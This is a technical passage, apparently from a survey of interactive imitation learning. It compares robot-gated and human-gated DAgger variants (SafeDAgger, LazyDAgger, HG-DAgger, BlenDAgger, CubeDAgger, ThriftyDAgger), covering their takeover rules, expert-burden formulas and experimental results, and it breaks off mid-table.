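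Much of this saving comes from how Zhang and Cho set up the comparison. In their version of DAgger, the learner drives alone after the initial demonstrations, so they could have drawn the 30,000 images after each drive and asked the expert to label only those. Better evidence for data efficiency is that SafeDAgger produced the better policy when both methods trained on the same number of labels. Zhang and Cho suspect that the classifier works like a curriculum, choosing examples of suitable difficulty as the policy improves. The expert's takeovers also let the car travel further before a crash, and so collect more varied data.

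### How the prediction differs from ensemble variance

The main advantage of SafeDAgger's classifier over an ensemble's doubt is that it can spot a consistent error in a familiar kind of state. Doubt depends only on the networks' outputs, so it stays low if all the networks turn too late into sharp bends. The classifier is trained on labelled examples of the policy's mistakes, so it can learn that the policy and the expert differ there. Zhang and Cho looked at frames that their classifier had judged after the cloning stage, and it seemed to react to sharp curves and to other cars.

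The ensemble has the advantage in unfamiliar states because its networks have at least some tendency to disagree where no data constrain them. A single classifier learns a boundary between safe and unsafe, and it places even a state unlike anything in its data on one side or the other. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that classifiers built from rectified linear units, a standard component that SafeDAgger's classifier also uses, almost always give confident answers far from their training data. A confident "unsafe" takes a little of the expert's time, but a confident "safe" leaves the learner driving. The result doesn't determine which answer the classifier will give, so it is a reason for caution rather than proof that SafeDAgger fails.

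Zhang and Cho expected the classifier to cope better with unseen states than the policy, partly because it has its own dataset. That dataset probably helps, since it shows the classifier the policy's errors in states the policy has not memorised. But the expert drove while the data was collected, so it covers much the same situations as the first demonstrations. The classifier also shares the policy's visual features, so if the policy's layers discard a detail, such as an unusual obstacle, the classifier cannot use it either.

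Daniel Seita, later a co-author of LazyDAgger, raised another puzzle on his blog, danieltakeshi (2020). Each round trains the policy to match the expert on all the states collected so far, and the classifier's data increasingly consist of those same states. If the training works, the discrepancies there are small, so the classifier has few of the unsafe examples it most needs. The separate dataset reduces this problem, but it stays the same size while the shared data grow.

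Cronrath, Jorge and colleagues, in *BAgger*, tried to fix the weakness in unfamiliar states by predicting the size of the discrepancy along with an uncertainty. The learner acts only if

predicted discrepancy + 2 × standard deviation of the prediction ≤ τ.

The robot calls the expert when it predicts a large discrepancy between its action and the expert's, or when it has too little data to tell. It makes this prediction with a Gaussian process or a dropout network that approximates one.

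The comparison used two simulated robots. Reacher is a two-joint arm that has to reach a new target in every episode, so it often enters new states. Its rewards are negative, so a total closer to zero is better. Hopper is a figure that hops forward, repeatedly passing through similar states. For Hopper, a higher total is better.

| Task | Method | Expert queries | Total reward during training |
|---|---|---|---|
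| Reacher | DAgger | 5,000 | −14,800 |
| Reacher | SafeDAgger | 1,656 | −46,700 |
| Reacher | BAgger | 1,872 | −800 |
| Hopper | DAgger | 25,355 | 98,400 |
| Hopper | SafeDAgger | 9,980 | 100,200 |
| Hopper | BAgger | 8,293 | 110,900 |

On Reacher, SafeDAgger made two thirds fewer queries than DAgger, which ignores the state when it decides who acts, but performed much worse during training. On Hopper it performed about as well as DAgger, again with far fewer queries. One would expect this if the classifier works in familiar states and fails in new ones. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from a short workshop paper that proposes the winning method, and because SafeDAgger's results depend a lot on how good the classifier is at the start.

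Even a perfect classifier would only reproduce the discrepancy rule, so it would still leave the learner in control when the learner's action agrees with the expert's by chance. Menda and colleagues used the expert's true action in their pendulum test, so prediction error did not cause the failures they recorded under the discrepancy rule.

The classifier also needs repeated retraining or recalibration, because its labels and input features change whenever the policy does. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) counts this need, which also applies to thresholds on doubt, among the main obstacles to using robot-gated methods on a large scale.

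### Why control keeps switching back and forth

SafeDAgger runs its classifier at every step, whether the learner or the expert is in control. The expert takes over when the classifier's output changes to "unsafe", and the learner regains control as soon as it changes back to "safe". A single corrective action may be enough to bring the robot just inside the safe region, where the learner resumes, repeats its mistake and triggers another takeover.

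Suppose that a car's predicted discrepancy rises by 0.01 with each action of the learner, as the car drifts out of its lane, and falls by 0.01 with each action of the expert. The expert takes over whenever it exceeds 0.10. At 0.11 the expert acts once, which brings the value down to 0.10. The learner then acts once and brings it back to 0.11. If the expert instead keeps control until the value is below 0.05, each intervention lasts seven actions, and the learner then drives for seven steps before it needs help again. Over 28 steps the two rules compare as follows:

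| Expert returns control when the discrepancy is | Interventions | Expert actions | Context switches, both directions | Different states labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 or less | 14 | 14 | 28 | 1 |
| Below 0.05 | 2 | 14 | 4 | 7 |

The expert does the same amount of driving under both rules, but the second rule interrupts them far less. It also yields better data, because the expert demonstrates the whole way back to the middle of the lane, while under the first rule they repeat the same small correction 14 times from the edge of the safe region.

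Errors in the classifier make the switching worse, because a prediction near the threshold can flip from one image to the next when nothing on the road has changed. Other gates can have the same problem. EnsembleDAgger, for example, checks its limits independently at each step, so control would pass back and forth if doubt fluctuated around χ.

A count of queries doesn't reflect any of this. As danieltakeshi noted in the same post, help at steps 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 takes as many queries as help at steps 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, but a person would presumably prefer the unbroken stretch. The spacing makes no difference to a program, which may be why the issue received little attention while programs played the expert.

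### What LazyDAgger changes

Like SafeDAgger, LazyDAgger calls the expert when the classifier predicts a discrepancy above a threshold β_H. Once the expert has control, the robot stops using the classifier. The expert is already supplying actions, so the robot can compare them with the actions it would have taken and measure the true discrepancy without extra work from the expert. Classifier errors can therefore no longer end an intervention too early.

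The robot takes control back only when the true discrepancy falls below a second threshold, β_R, which is lower than β_H. This gap, called hysteresis, keeps control from switching back and forth rapidly. A thermostat uses the same method when it turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. When Hoque and colleagues used LazyDAgger as a baseline for ThriftyDAgger, they set β_H to 0.015 and β_R to a quarter of that.

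This return rule can hand control back too early or too late. The learner and the expert can agree by chance in a single state, and the robot then regains control in a place it has not mastered. A low β_R makes this rarer but doesn't rule it out. Control can return too late when there is more than one good action. For example, if the learner and the expert would pass an obstacle on different sides, the expert has to keep driving until the robot is past it.

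The last change is to add random noise to the expert's actions before they reach the motors, but train on the actions the expert intended. The noise knocks the robot slightly off course, and the expert's next action shows how to recover. Cronrath and colleagues describe an earlier method, DART, that uses the same technique to force the expert to demonstrate corrections around the best path.

Noise is especially sensible in long interventions, because these are mostly ordinary demonstrations, which contain few mistakes to recover from. With a human expert, however, the noise could make the controls feel unreliable. In a bottleneck, it might cause the kind of error the person took over to prevent.

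Later methods kept the return rule but replaced the classifier. ThriftyDAgger uses an ensemble to help decide when to call the expert, but it measures the actual difference between the robot's and the expert's actions before the robot takes control back. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) uses a different learned signal for the takeover, and its robot also resumes once the measured difference is small enough.

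### When longer interventions save time

Longer interventions reduce the number of switches but may require more actions from the expert. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how long a switch takes. In the LazyDAgger paper's burden formula, B = L × C + D, fewer context switches (C) lower the burden as long as the number of expert actions (D) stays the same. When LazyDAgger needs more expert actions than SafeDAgger, the two methods impose the same burden at a latency of

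L = (LazyDAgger's D − SafeDAgger's D) / (SafeDAgger's C − LazyDAgger's C).

The break-even latency is the number of extra expert actions LazyDAgger needs for each switch it avoids. LazyDAgger burdens the expert less if a switch takes longer than that.

Hoque and colleagues wrote the formula differently in the ThriftyDAgger paper:

B = C × (L + I).

In the ThriftyDAgger formula, I is the average number of expert actions per intervention, C counts only switches to the human, and L is the combined latency of switching to the human and back. Ten takeovers of two actions each give a burden of 20L + 20 in the LazyDAgger formula and 10L + 20 in the ThriftyDAgger formula. If a person loses three steps at each change of control, L is 3 in the first formula and 6 in the second, so both give a burden of 80. The formulas give the same result as long as the switch count and latency are defined as in the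 same paper. Using ThriftyDAgger's switch count in LazyDAgger's formula without changing L halves the burden attributed to switching.

### Results in simulation

Hoque and colleagues compared LazyDAgger with SafeDAgger on three simulated continuous-control tasks. LazyDAgger reduced context switches by 79%, 56% and 46%, an average of 60%, without making the trained policies worse. The break-even latencies were 0, 4.3 and 7.6 steps.

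In the task with a break-even latency of 0, LazyDAgger reduced switches without requiring more expert actions, so it took less of the expert's time at any latency. In the task with the highest break-even latency, the expert had to perform 7.6 more actions for every switch avoided, so LazyDAgger saved time only if a switch took longer than 7.6 actions. At 30 steps per second, as in Zhang and Cho's driving simulator, 7.6 actions last a quarter of a second, and nobody can put down other work and take over a robot that fast. If each action took five seconds, 7.6 of them would last 38 seconds. A person already at the controls would probably switch faster than that, so SafeDAgger would take less of their time.

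The reduction in switching can be even larger with human experts. In the ThriftyDAgger paper's peg-insertion trials, SafeDAgger switched to the expert 334 times during training and LazyDAgger 82 times. However, LazyDAgger's takeover threshold there was nearly twice as high, which must account for some of the difference.

### Folding fabric with a real robot

The physical test used an ABB YuMi robot that had to fold fabric, with ten trials per method and a human expert to help.

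| | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Successful trials | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Context switches, both directions | 53 | 21 |
| Expert actions | 34 | 43 |

LazyDAgger needed nine more expert actions than SafeDAgger but 32 fewer switches, so the break-even latency is 9/32, or about 0.28, of the time one action takes. SafeDAgger would be less of a burden only if the person could switch faster than that. The counts also imply that a typical SafeDAgger intervention lasted between one and two actions, while LazyDAgger's lasted about four.

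Burden alone understates the difference, because SafeDAgger usually failed the task even with the expert's help. It used 34 expert actions and folded the fabric in two of its ten trials, or 17 actions per success. LazyDAgger used between five and six per success. Ten trials per method is a small sample, but if the two methods were equally reliable, a gap this wide in their success rates would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

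Hysteresis does not explain this result, because Hoque and colleagues set β_R equal to β_H in the fabric trials, which left no gap between the two thresholds. They also added no noise and did not update the policy during the trials. The gating rules therefore differed only while the expert was in control, when SafeDAgger relied on its classifier and LazyDAgger measured the true discrepancy. The trials are good evidence that a robot should measure the discrepancy when it can, but they did not test the benefit of a second, lower threshold. The support for that comes from the simulations, where the methods also differed in noise, although noise is unlikely to have caused a large drop in switching.

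Both of LazyDAgger's failures happened because the robot did not request help when it needed it. A different rule for returning control could not have prevented them, because such a rule applies only after the expert has taken over. LazyDAgger still relies on SafeDAgger's classifier to detect trouble. Lowering β_H would make it call the expert sooner but cause more interruptions, and it would not help in states that the classifier wrongly classifies as clearly safe.

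## Letting the human decide when to take over

LazyDAgger failed to fold the fabric only when the robot did not request help. In Human-Gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), a person instead watches throughout and decides when to take over and when to hand back control. HG-DAgger still trains an ensemble, but it uses the ensemble's disagreement to learn which states are dangerous, not to decide when the expert takes over.

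### How HG-DAgger works

In the driving study by Kelly and colleagues, the procedure ran as follows:

1. The expert drives, and the learner trains on the recordings by behaviour cloning.
2. The learner drives while the expert watches.
3. When the expert judges that the car has entered an unsafe region, they turn the steering wheel and have control at once. The program logs the ensemble's doubt at that moment.
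4. The expert steers back to safety and keeps sole control until satisfied, then presses a button to return it. Only the expert's actions during this stretch join the training data.
5. After a number of runs the learner retrains on all the data, and the next round starts at step 2.

Kelly and colleagues define the permitted set as the states that the expert considers safe. The gate g equals 1 outside this set and 0 inside it. The set exists only in the expert's judgement, so nobody writes it down.

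That judgement can draw on things the learner never observes. The learner in the study received only seven numbers, such as the car's speed and the distance to the next obstacle in each lane, whereas the driver saw the whole scene. A danger that doesn't affect those numbers won't make the networks disagree, but the driver may still notice it. However, the learner can't fully imitate a correction that depends on something it can't observe.

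### The case for uninterrupted control

Kelly and colleagues' main assumption is that people give better labels when they have control for a whole stretch. DAgger chooses at random, at each step, whether the expert or the learner controls the car, so some of the expert's commands never reach it. If the expert gets half of all steps, a new command waits one step on average before it takes effect. That is 33 milliseconds at 30 steps per second but 200 milliseconds at five.

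Delays of that size matter in fast tasks. In *ExtremControl* (2026), a study of remotely operated humanoid robots, the share of ping-pong balls the operator returned fell from 80% to 20% as artificial delay raised the total delay from about 50 to 200 milliseconds. According to *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), accumulated delay makes operators misjudge the robot's state and overcompensate. With DAgger, these exaggerated movements would go straight into the training data as correct actions.

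At the other extreme, the learner acts alone and a person labels its states afterwards. In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) had ten students teach a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. Each student gave 20 demonstrations by remote control, then gave 40 more and separately labelled 40 of the robot's own runs by watching them at half speed and marking the right movement with a mouse. Policies trained on demonstrations alone succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with 40% for those trained with the later labels.

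Five of the students also labelled runs they had driven themselves. Their labels correlated with their actual commands at 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for extending the arm, so people were poor at saying what they would have done. But label quality may not explain the whole gap in success. The robot's own runs also led into awkward states that needed complicated recoveries, and Laskey and colleagues found that the networks predicted the labels from these runs less accurately. HG-DAgger doesn't avoid this second problem, since its corrections also start from the learner's mistakes.

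### How switching can destabilise a system

Two good controllers can fail when they alternate. In a made-up example, a car has a position error p and a heading error h. At each step, controller A changes (p, h) to (0, 2p), and controller B changes it to (2h, 0). Either controller alone removes both errors within two steps. But if they take turns from (1, 0), with A first, the errors go to (0, 2), (4, 0), (0, 8) and (16, 0), doubling at every step. If each controller keeps control for two steps at a time, both errors fall to zero.

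Control theorists call the minimum time between switches the dwell time. In *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems*, Shorten, Wirth and colleagues review the result that a system remains stable if it switches slowly enough between stable linear controllers. A person who keeps control until the car is safe provides something like a dwell time, although nothing in HG-DAgger enforces one. The theorem doesn't apply to HG-DAgger, because a half-trained learner may be unstable on its own and a person is not a fixed linear controller. The result shows that rapid switching can be dangerous in principle, but not how often this happens when people teach robots.

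Kelly and colleagues give a more practical example from aviation. A pilot trying to steady an aircraft can over-correct and make it oscillate. When a control system alters the pilot's inputs, the pilot often notices the loss of authority and responds more strongly, so the pilot and the system work against each other.

### A danger threshold from the human's takeovers

EnsembleDAgger needs a limit on doubt, but Menda and colleagues had no method for choosing one. HG-DAgger computes a limit from the log of takeovers. The car has two commands, steering and speed, so the ensemble's proposals have two variances. Kelly and colleagues combine them into one number,

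doubt = √(variance of steering² + variance of speed²).

With variances of 0.03 and 0.04, doubt is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05. The threshold is the mean of the last quarter of the log:

threshold = sum of the last n/4 logged doubts ÷ (n/4),

where n is the number of takeovers. Suppose the expert took over 12 times and the last three entries are 0.05, 0.09 and 0.04. The threshold is then 0.18/3 = 0.06. The nine earlier entries don't count, because they come from less trained policies that resemble the final one less. Using only the very last entry would be more relevant still but would rest on a single takeover, and a quarter of the log is a compromise.

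An average is an odd choice if the threshold is meant to trigger takeovers. In the example, the expert took over at doubts of 0.05 and 0.04, so a gate set at 0.06 would have left the learner driving in two of the three cases. The log also has no entries for moments when the expert let the learner drive, so the calculation doesn't account for how often doubt exceeds the threshold in harmless states.

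Kelly and colleagues used the threshold only to assess the finished policy, but they suggest that a deployed car could use it to hand control to a more cautious controller. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for checking robot policies, likewise notes that the trained policy can flag risky states by itself. During training, the human would then partly be calibrating an automatic gate for later use.

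### The driving study

The task was to weave between parked cars on a two-lane, one-way road. The cars stood about 30 metres apart, each in a randomly chosen lane. Behaviour cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger all started from the same policy, cloned from 10,000 expert labels. Each method then added 2,000 labels in each of five rounds, except that HG-DAgger added fewer in the last round because the learner no longer needed enough help to produce 2,000.

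In simulation, HG-DAgger's collision and road-departure rates fell faster and more steadily than those of the other two methods. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the learner had more control. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the lag the driver felt had begun to spoil the driver's labels, but they did not measure label quality. The learner's growing share of control may also have taken the car into states harder to learn from.

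The comparison also gives every method the same number of labels, but not the same amount of human time. DAgger gets a label at every step, while HG-DAgger gets them only during corrections. If an HG-DAgger learner needs help on a tenth of all steps, the human must watch 20,000 steps of driving to collect 2,000 labels.

To test the threshold, Kelly and colleagues started the trained policy in simulated states with doubt either below or above it.

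| Starting state | Collisions per km | Road departures per km | Mean length of a departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt below the threshold | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 s |
| Doubt above the threshold | 7.5 | 12.1 | 3.7 s |

Collisions were about 12 times rarer and road departures about 20 times rarer when the policy started with doubt below the threshold. This is good evidence that doubt rises with danger in this task, though the departure figure may be inflated. The starting positions spanned 12 metres from side to side, but the road was only 6 metres wide, so some starts must have been off the road. Doubt was probably higher there, since the demonstrations kept to the road.

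A second test mapped doubt over the car's surroundings and checked how well the threshold separated free road from obstacles and the ground beyond the road. Over 40 random layouts, the learned threshold was close to the best possible on every measure tested. In the illustrated layout, raising the threshold by a fairly small factor marked dangerous areas as safe, and lowering it marked safe areas as dangerous, so a designer who guessed the value could easily get it wrong.

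The final test used a real car with simulated obstacles. A safety driver sat in the car while the expert, who could see the obstacles, used a second steering wheel and pedals.

| Method | Collisions | Road departures |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

HG-DAgger's distribution of steering angles was also 21% closer to the human's than DAgger's was. Kelly and colleagues warn that the small amount of data limits the statistical significance of the results, which they say show only that HG-DAgger is a good candidate for further testing. The rates they report imply that the cloned and DAgger policies each drove about a kilometre. Over that distance, a policy that left the road three times per kilometre on average would still have about a 5% chance of never leaving it, so the difference between HG-DAgger and DAgger could easily be due to chance.

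The study didn't test any robot-gated method, such as EnsembleDAgger or SafeDAgger. Its results favor human gating over switching control at random and over collecting more demonstrations, but they can't show that a person chooses better moments to take over than an ensemble would.

### The cost of watching

HG-DAgger relies on the expert for safety during training, so the expert has to watch constantly, even during long stretches when nothing goes wrong. *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026) points out that this effectively limits each expert to one robot. As the learner improves and makes fewer mistakes, the expert also spends more time watching for each correction.

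Kelly and colleagues say in a footnote that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where the expert cannot quickly recognise an unsafe situation and react to it. A driver passing parked cars at walking or cycling speed usually has time to do this, but someone supervising a legged robot that can fall over in half a second may not. If they take over late, the robot is already in a state that is hard to recover from.

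The expert must also be able to perform the recovery well for sole human control to help the learner. In *BlenDAgger*, Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected corrections from 14 people with little robot experience. In a task that involved scooping almonds into a bag, training on their HG-DAgger corrections reduced the policy's full-task success to 0% in both rounds tested. The same method had improved policies when trained operators supplied the data.

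### The jump at the moment of takeover

A human gate avoids the rapid switching that comes from tossing a coin to decide who is in control, but each takeover can still be abrupt because the human's first command may be far from the learner's last one. This is much less noticeable with a steering wheel, where the driver's hands are already near a sensible position, than with a robot hand. If the robot is gripping a drill while the operator's own hand is open, the robot's hand will open when it starts copying the operator's.

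In *Hand-in-the-Loop*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a robot with two arms and two many-jointed hands. Switching directly to the operator's hand position often made the robot drop its tool or release the drill's trigger. They changed the controls so that the robot's fingers followed only the movements the operator made after taking over, and stayed still if the operator did. This reduced the average jump in the command by 99.8% in a task with a bread clip, and the robot kept its grip in nearly all trials of both tasks.

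Another solution is to combine the two commands during a correction. In BlenDAgger, the human still decides when to intervene, but the robot then executes

(1 − α) × human's action + α × learner's action.

The value of α falls towards 0, which means full human control, when the two actions point in different directions, when the current state is far from the training data, or when the human pushes the controls hard. Smith and colleagues measured that distance with a single policy rather than an ensemble. With data from trained operators, BlenDAgger's final policies put a can in a cupboard in 70% of trials, against 40% for HG-DAgger, and scooped the almonds in 50%, against 15%. Each policy had only 20 trials, but BlenDAgger was ahead after every round on both tasks.

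The commands also changed 57% less abruptly at the start and end of interventions. But the inexperienced participants didn't find BlenDAgger smoother, and the study found no clear difference in workload. Smoother commands may therefore benefit the robot more than the person controlling it.

Blending reduces the human's authority. In a simulated coffee-making task, the robot's movement came close to the human's command after 0.15 seconds with HG-DAgger and 0.20 seconds with BlenDAgger. With α fixed at 0.5, it took 1.15 seconds, which is a long time if the human is trying to prevent a collision.

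### CubeDAgger: replacing the switch with a consensus

Kobayashi's CubeDAgger keeps the ensemble but removes the switch. Kobayashi argues that delays and sudden changes of command do little harm in slow tasks, such as moving an object on a table, but can make a walking robot lose its balance. A human gate doesn't solve this, because people also react late. CubeDAgger makes three changes to EnsembleDAgger.

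The first controls the spread of the ensemble during training. An extra term in the loss pushes the largest distance between any network's action and the expert's below the limit on doubt, but keeps it above zero so that the networks don't become identical. Training therefore adapts the networks to the limit, whereas in an ordinary ensemble a limit of 0.1 has no fixed meaning. But it does this only in labelled states, and still doesn't directly control how far the networks disagree in unfamiliar ones.

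The second change is the consensus. The robot executes the action c that minimises

Σ wₖ × |aₖ − c|ᵖ,

where the actions aₖ are the networks' proposals together with the expert's action, and the wₖ are their weights. With p = 2, c is the weighted mean. As p falls towards 1, c approaches the median, which ignores outliers, and for very large p it approaches the midpoint between the two most extreme actions. The method sets p at each step from the shape of the distribution of proposals. A network's weight rises with its confidence in its own action, and the expert's weight rises as the networks' proposals move away from the expert's.

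The effect is clearest when all the networks make the same error. Suppose they output steering commands close to 0.50 and the expert steers at −0.20. EnsembleDAgger's discrepancy rule would switch from 0.50 to −0.20 in one step. If the expert has half the total weight in CubeDAgger, the robot executes about 0.15, which is a gentler change but still turns the robot the wrong way. The consensus can also fail when there are two good actions, because a compromise between them may be a bad one.

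The third change adds noise to the learner's actions so that the robot visits more varied states. CubeDAgger's noise drifts slowly, because independent noise at every step would make the robot shake. With steps of 0.05 seconds and a time constant of 3 seconds, each noise value keeps about 98% of the previous one.

Kobayashi tested these changes one at a time, with programs as the experts, in three simulated tasks: pushing an object, moving a two-legged robot forward while it stood on its head, and walking on six legs. Each condition was repeated with 21 random seeds. With the spread control alone, scores during training stayed about as high as under EnsembleDAgger's strict discrepancy threshold of 0.1, and the trained policies coped better with random disturbances. Adding the consensus made the policies as robust as those trained with the loose threshold of 1, but lowered scores during training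 much less than that threshold did. The drifting noise made the policies more robust still and lowered the scores slightly more.

The test with a human expert used the four-legged robot that scoops up balls with a net. Kobayashi had abandoned EnsembleDAgger in this test after one trial. A version of CubeDAgger with independent noise avoided the sudden switches, but the shaking camera image gave the expert motion sickness, and that trial also ended early. The full method completed three trials of 30 one-minute episodes each. The learner and expert together missed two of the 270 balls.

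The learners did less well alone, scooping up all three balls in eight of 15 tests after training. In most of the other tests they got two, often because the net hid the last ball from the camera. Half an hour of teaching is still very little for a policy that starts untrained, and neither baseline scooped up all three balls in any of its tests. But each baseline had only one trial, and HG-DAgger was not one of the baselines.

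CubeDAgger also loses the main advantage of a robot gate, which is that the expert can do something else until the robot requests help. The consensus requires the expert's action at every step, so the expert operates the controls for the full 30 minutes. HG-DAgger requires as much attention from the expert but much less steering.

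## Adding an estimate of task failure to ensemble disagreement

HG-DAgger and CubeDAgger need the expert's attention throughout training. ThriftyDAgger goes back to letting the robot request help, and it uses ensemble disagreement as one of its triggers. It also trains another network to estimate how likely the robot is to fail the task from its current state, because a robot can fail even in states it has seen many times.

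### Stuck in a familiar place

In one of the tasks Hoque and colleagues used to test ThriftyDAgger, a simulated robot arm picks up a ring and lowers it over a fixed cylinder. The grasp and the placement are both bottlenecks with little room for error, like inserting a pod into a coffee machine in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020).

Suppose the robot lowers the ring slightly off centre and wedges it against the side of the cylinder. The policy's input, which is the robot's joint angles and the ring's pose, is almost the same as in the demonstrations, where the ring passed close to this position on its way down. All the networks therefore output a downward push, so their disagreement stays low, the learner keeps control and the ring stays stuck.

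A small error in a bottleneck can also put the robot in a state that the demonstrations don't cover. Ensemble disagreement may then rise, but the ring may already have slipped out of the gripper. Cai and colleagues object more broadly that a gate based on action variance rarely triggers expert intervention in frequently visited states, even when the robot acts differently from the expert there.

Predicting the discrepancy between the robot's and the expert's actions, as SafeDAgger does, doesn't solve this either, because a discrepancy that is harmless in free space can ruin a grasp. The decision to hand over control should depend on whether the robot will still complete the task.

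### Novelty

ThriftyDAgger's name for doubt is novelty. Five networks each train on their own bootstrapped sample of the expert's data. An action in the ring task has five components, which control movement along three axes, rotation and the gripper. The robot computes the variance of the networks' proposals for each component and takes the average:

novelty(s) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_d) / d,

where v₁ is the variance of the first component and d is the number of components. If the networks agree on everything except the rotation, where the variance is 0.05, novelty is 0.01. It would also be 0.01 if every component had a variance of 0.01. The average can therefore understate a disagreement about one component, even when the whole task depends on it, as it may on the moment when the gripper opens.

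### Risk

The second measure starts from the learner's chance of success. Let G(s) be 1 if s is a goal state, such as one with the ring over the cylinder, and 0 otherwise. If the robot takes action a in state s and then follows the learner's policy, its discounted chance of reaching the goal is

Q(s, a) = expected value of G(s₀) + γG(s₁) + γ²G(s₂) + …,

where s₀ is the current state, s₁ the next one, and so on. The episode ends when the robot reaches the goal, so at most one term in the sum is above zero. Risk is then

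risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a).

The discount γ makes later successes count for slightly less. Hoque and colleagues set it to 0.9999, so a guaranteed success 100 steps away still counts as 0.99, and in practice risk is very close to the probability of failure. For example, if the learner would succeed from some state in 60% of attempts, each time after 100 steps, Q is about 0.59 and risk is about 0.41, while the probability of failure is 0.40.

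The idea comes from safe reinforcement learning. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) trained a network to estimate the discounted probability that a robot will violate a constraint, for example by hitting a wall. ThriftyDAgger instead estimates the discounted probability that the robot will reach the goal, and subtracts it from 1 to get the risk. A robot that stalls harmlessly therefore gets the same risk as one that breaks something, and a robot that knocks over a glass on its way to the goal counts as successful.

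### How the network learns to estimate success

Q depends on everything the learner might do later, so the robot can't compute it directly. A network learns to approximate it from single recorded steps, each consisting of a state s, an action a and the next state s′:

1. If s is a goal state, the target is 1.
2. Otherwise, the learner's policy proposes an action for s′, and the network estimates Q for that state and action. The target is γ times this estimate.
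3. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, ½ × (Q(s, a) − target)².

Suppose the network's estimate is 0.70 for an action that pushes the ring down, but 0.40 for the state that follows. The target is about 0.40 and the loss is ½ × 0.30² = 0.045, so training lowers the first estimate towards 0.40. Over many updates, the value of 1 at the goal spreads backwards to the states that lead there.

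Because step 2 uses the learner's action in s′, the network estimates the learner's chance of success even when the expert performed the recorded step. But the expert's steps alone would not show where the learner's actions lead. One passage in the ThriftyDAgger paper mentions only the expert's data for training the network, but the full algorithm uses steps by both the expert and the learner.

Goal states are rare in these data. The 30 demonstrations for the ring task contained 2,687 steps, or about 90 per success. Hoque and colleagues therefore made sure that 10% of the steps in each training batch contained a goal state.

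A stalled robot is a difficult case for this loss. If the wedged ring doesn't move, s′ is practically the same as s, so the target is 0.9999 times the current estimate. Repeated updates correctly push the estimate towards 0, but each one lowers the target by only 0.01%. The published loss also has no term for running out of time, so an estimate that starts too high could stay too high for a long time. A designer could avoid this by setting the target to 0 whenever an episode times out. Still, Hoque and colleagues show a wedged ring as an example of a state ThriftyDAgger classified as risky, so the network can evidently learn such cases.

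On the project's website, Hoque and colleagues argue that the estimate only needs to be accurate enough to separate clearly risky states from the rest, which takes much less data than reinforcement learning.

### When control changes hands

Each episode starts with the learner in control. Before every action, the robot computes novelty and risk, and the expert takes over if

novelty > novelty limit **or** risk > upper risk limit.

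The expert then acts from that same state. Control returns to the learner once

‖learner's action − expert's action‖² < discrepancy limit **and** risk < lower risk limit.

The gap between the two risk limits creates the same kind of hysteresis that LazyDAgger uses. The robot adds the expert's actions to the policy's training data and uses its own steps only to train the risk estimate. After each episode, it updates the policy, the risk estimate and the limits.

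The project's website shows one takeover of each kind from early in training. In one, the robot misses its grasp and ends up in an unfamiliar state, so novelty triggers the takeover. In the other, the ring starts in a position that is awkward for the still unskilled policy, and the high risk triggers the takeover.

Checking risk before returning control also helps with the wedged ring. When the expert starts to lift it, the learner may propose an upward movement too. LazyDAgger would return control as soon as the two actions were close enough, perhaps with the ring still touching the cylinder. ThriftyDAgger keeps the expert in control until the estimated risk has also fallen far enough.

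### Why the risk estimate counts only in familiar states

Like SafeDAgger's classifier, the risk estimate comes from a single network and can be confidently wrong in unfamiliar states. For example, the network might estimate the risk at 0.05 when the ring has rolled behind the robot's base. The takeover rule guards against this error because high novelty triggers a takeover whatever the risk estimate is. The risk estimate therefore affects the decision only when novelty is low.

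The risk network's training data should also cover those states, because it includes the expert's data, which the ensemble trains on too, and the learner's steps. But if the ensemble's five networks agree in an unfamiliar state, novelty stays low, and the robot relies on a risk estimate that may be meaningless.

While the expert is in control, Hoque and colleagues use the measured discrepancy instead of novelty. They treat a small discrepancy as a sign that the robot is in a familiar region, where the risk estimate can be trusted. But the robot and the expert can also agree by chance, and if the risk estimate is wrongly low as well, control returns to the robot too early. The robot checks novelty again before its next action, so if it is still in unfamiliar territory, it will probably call the expert back at once. The mistake then causes extra context switches but needn't lead to a long run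 of bad actions.

### A success signal and extra test episodes

Training the risk estimate requires a signal that the robot has reached the goal. A simulator can provide this automatically. On a physical robot, a person or a vision system has to judge whether the task is complete, and any mistakes carry over into the risk estimate. Menda and colleagues' EnsembleDAgger rule doesn't need this signal, but it does need the expert's action at every step.

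ThriftyDAgger also needs episodes in which the learner runs without help, because its risk estimate has to reflect what happens when nobody intervenes. In the ring task, the robot ran ten test episodes of up to 175 steps each for every 2,000 training steps, which could add as many as 1,750 steps. A physical robot routing a cable around four pegs ran five episodes of up to 100 steps each for every 500 training steps, which could double its running time. A comparison that counts only training steps leaves out these episodes.

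The expert does not step in to protect the learner during these tests. This is harmless in simulation, but a real robot could damage itself or its surroundings. Li and colleagues object in the Reward-DAgger paper that collecting failures may be undesirable or infeasible where safety is critical. Thananjeyan and colleagues ease a similar problem by starting from recorded constraint violations, which people can collect under supervision before the robot practises. Such recordings could make it safer to begin training ThriftyDAgger's estimate, but the learner changes with training, so the estimate would still need some recent data from the robot itself.

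### Turning a request rate into limits

With EnsembleDAgger, the designer has to guess the limit on doubt. With ThriftyDAgger, the user instead chooses α, the share of steps on which the robot should request help, and the robot derives all four limits from data.

| Limit | How the robot sets it |
|---|---|
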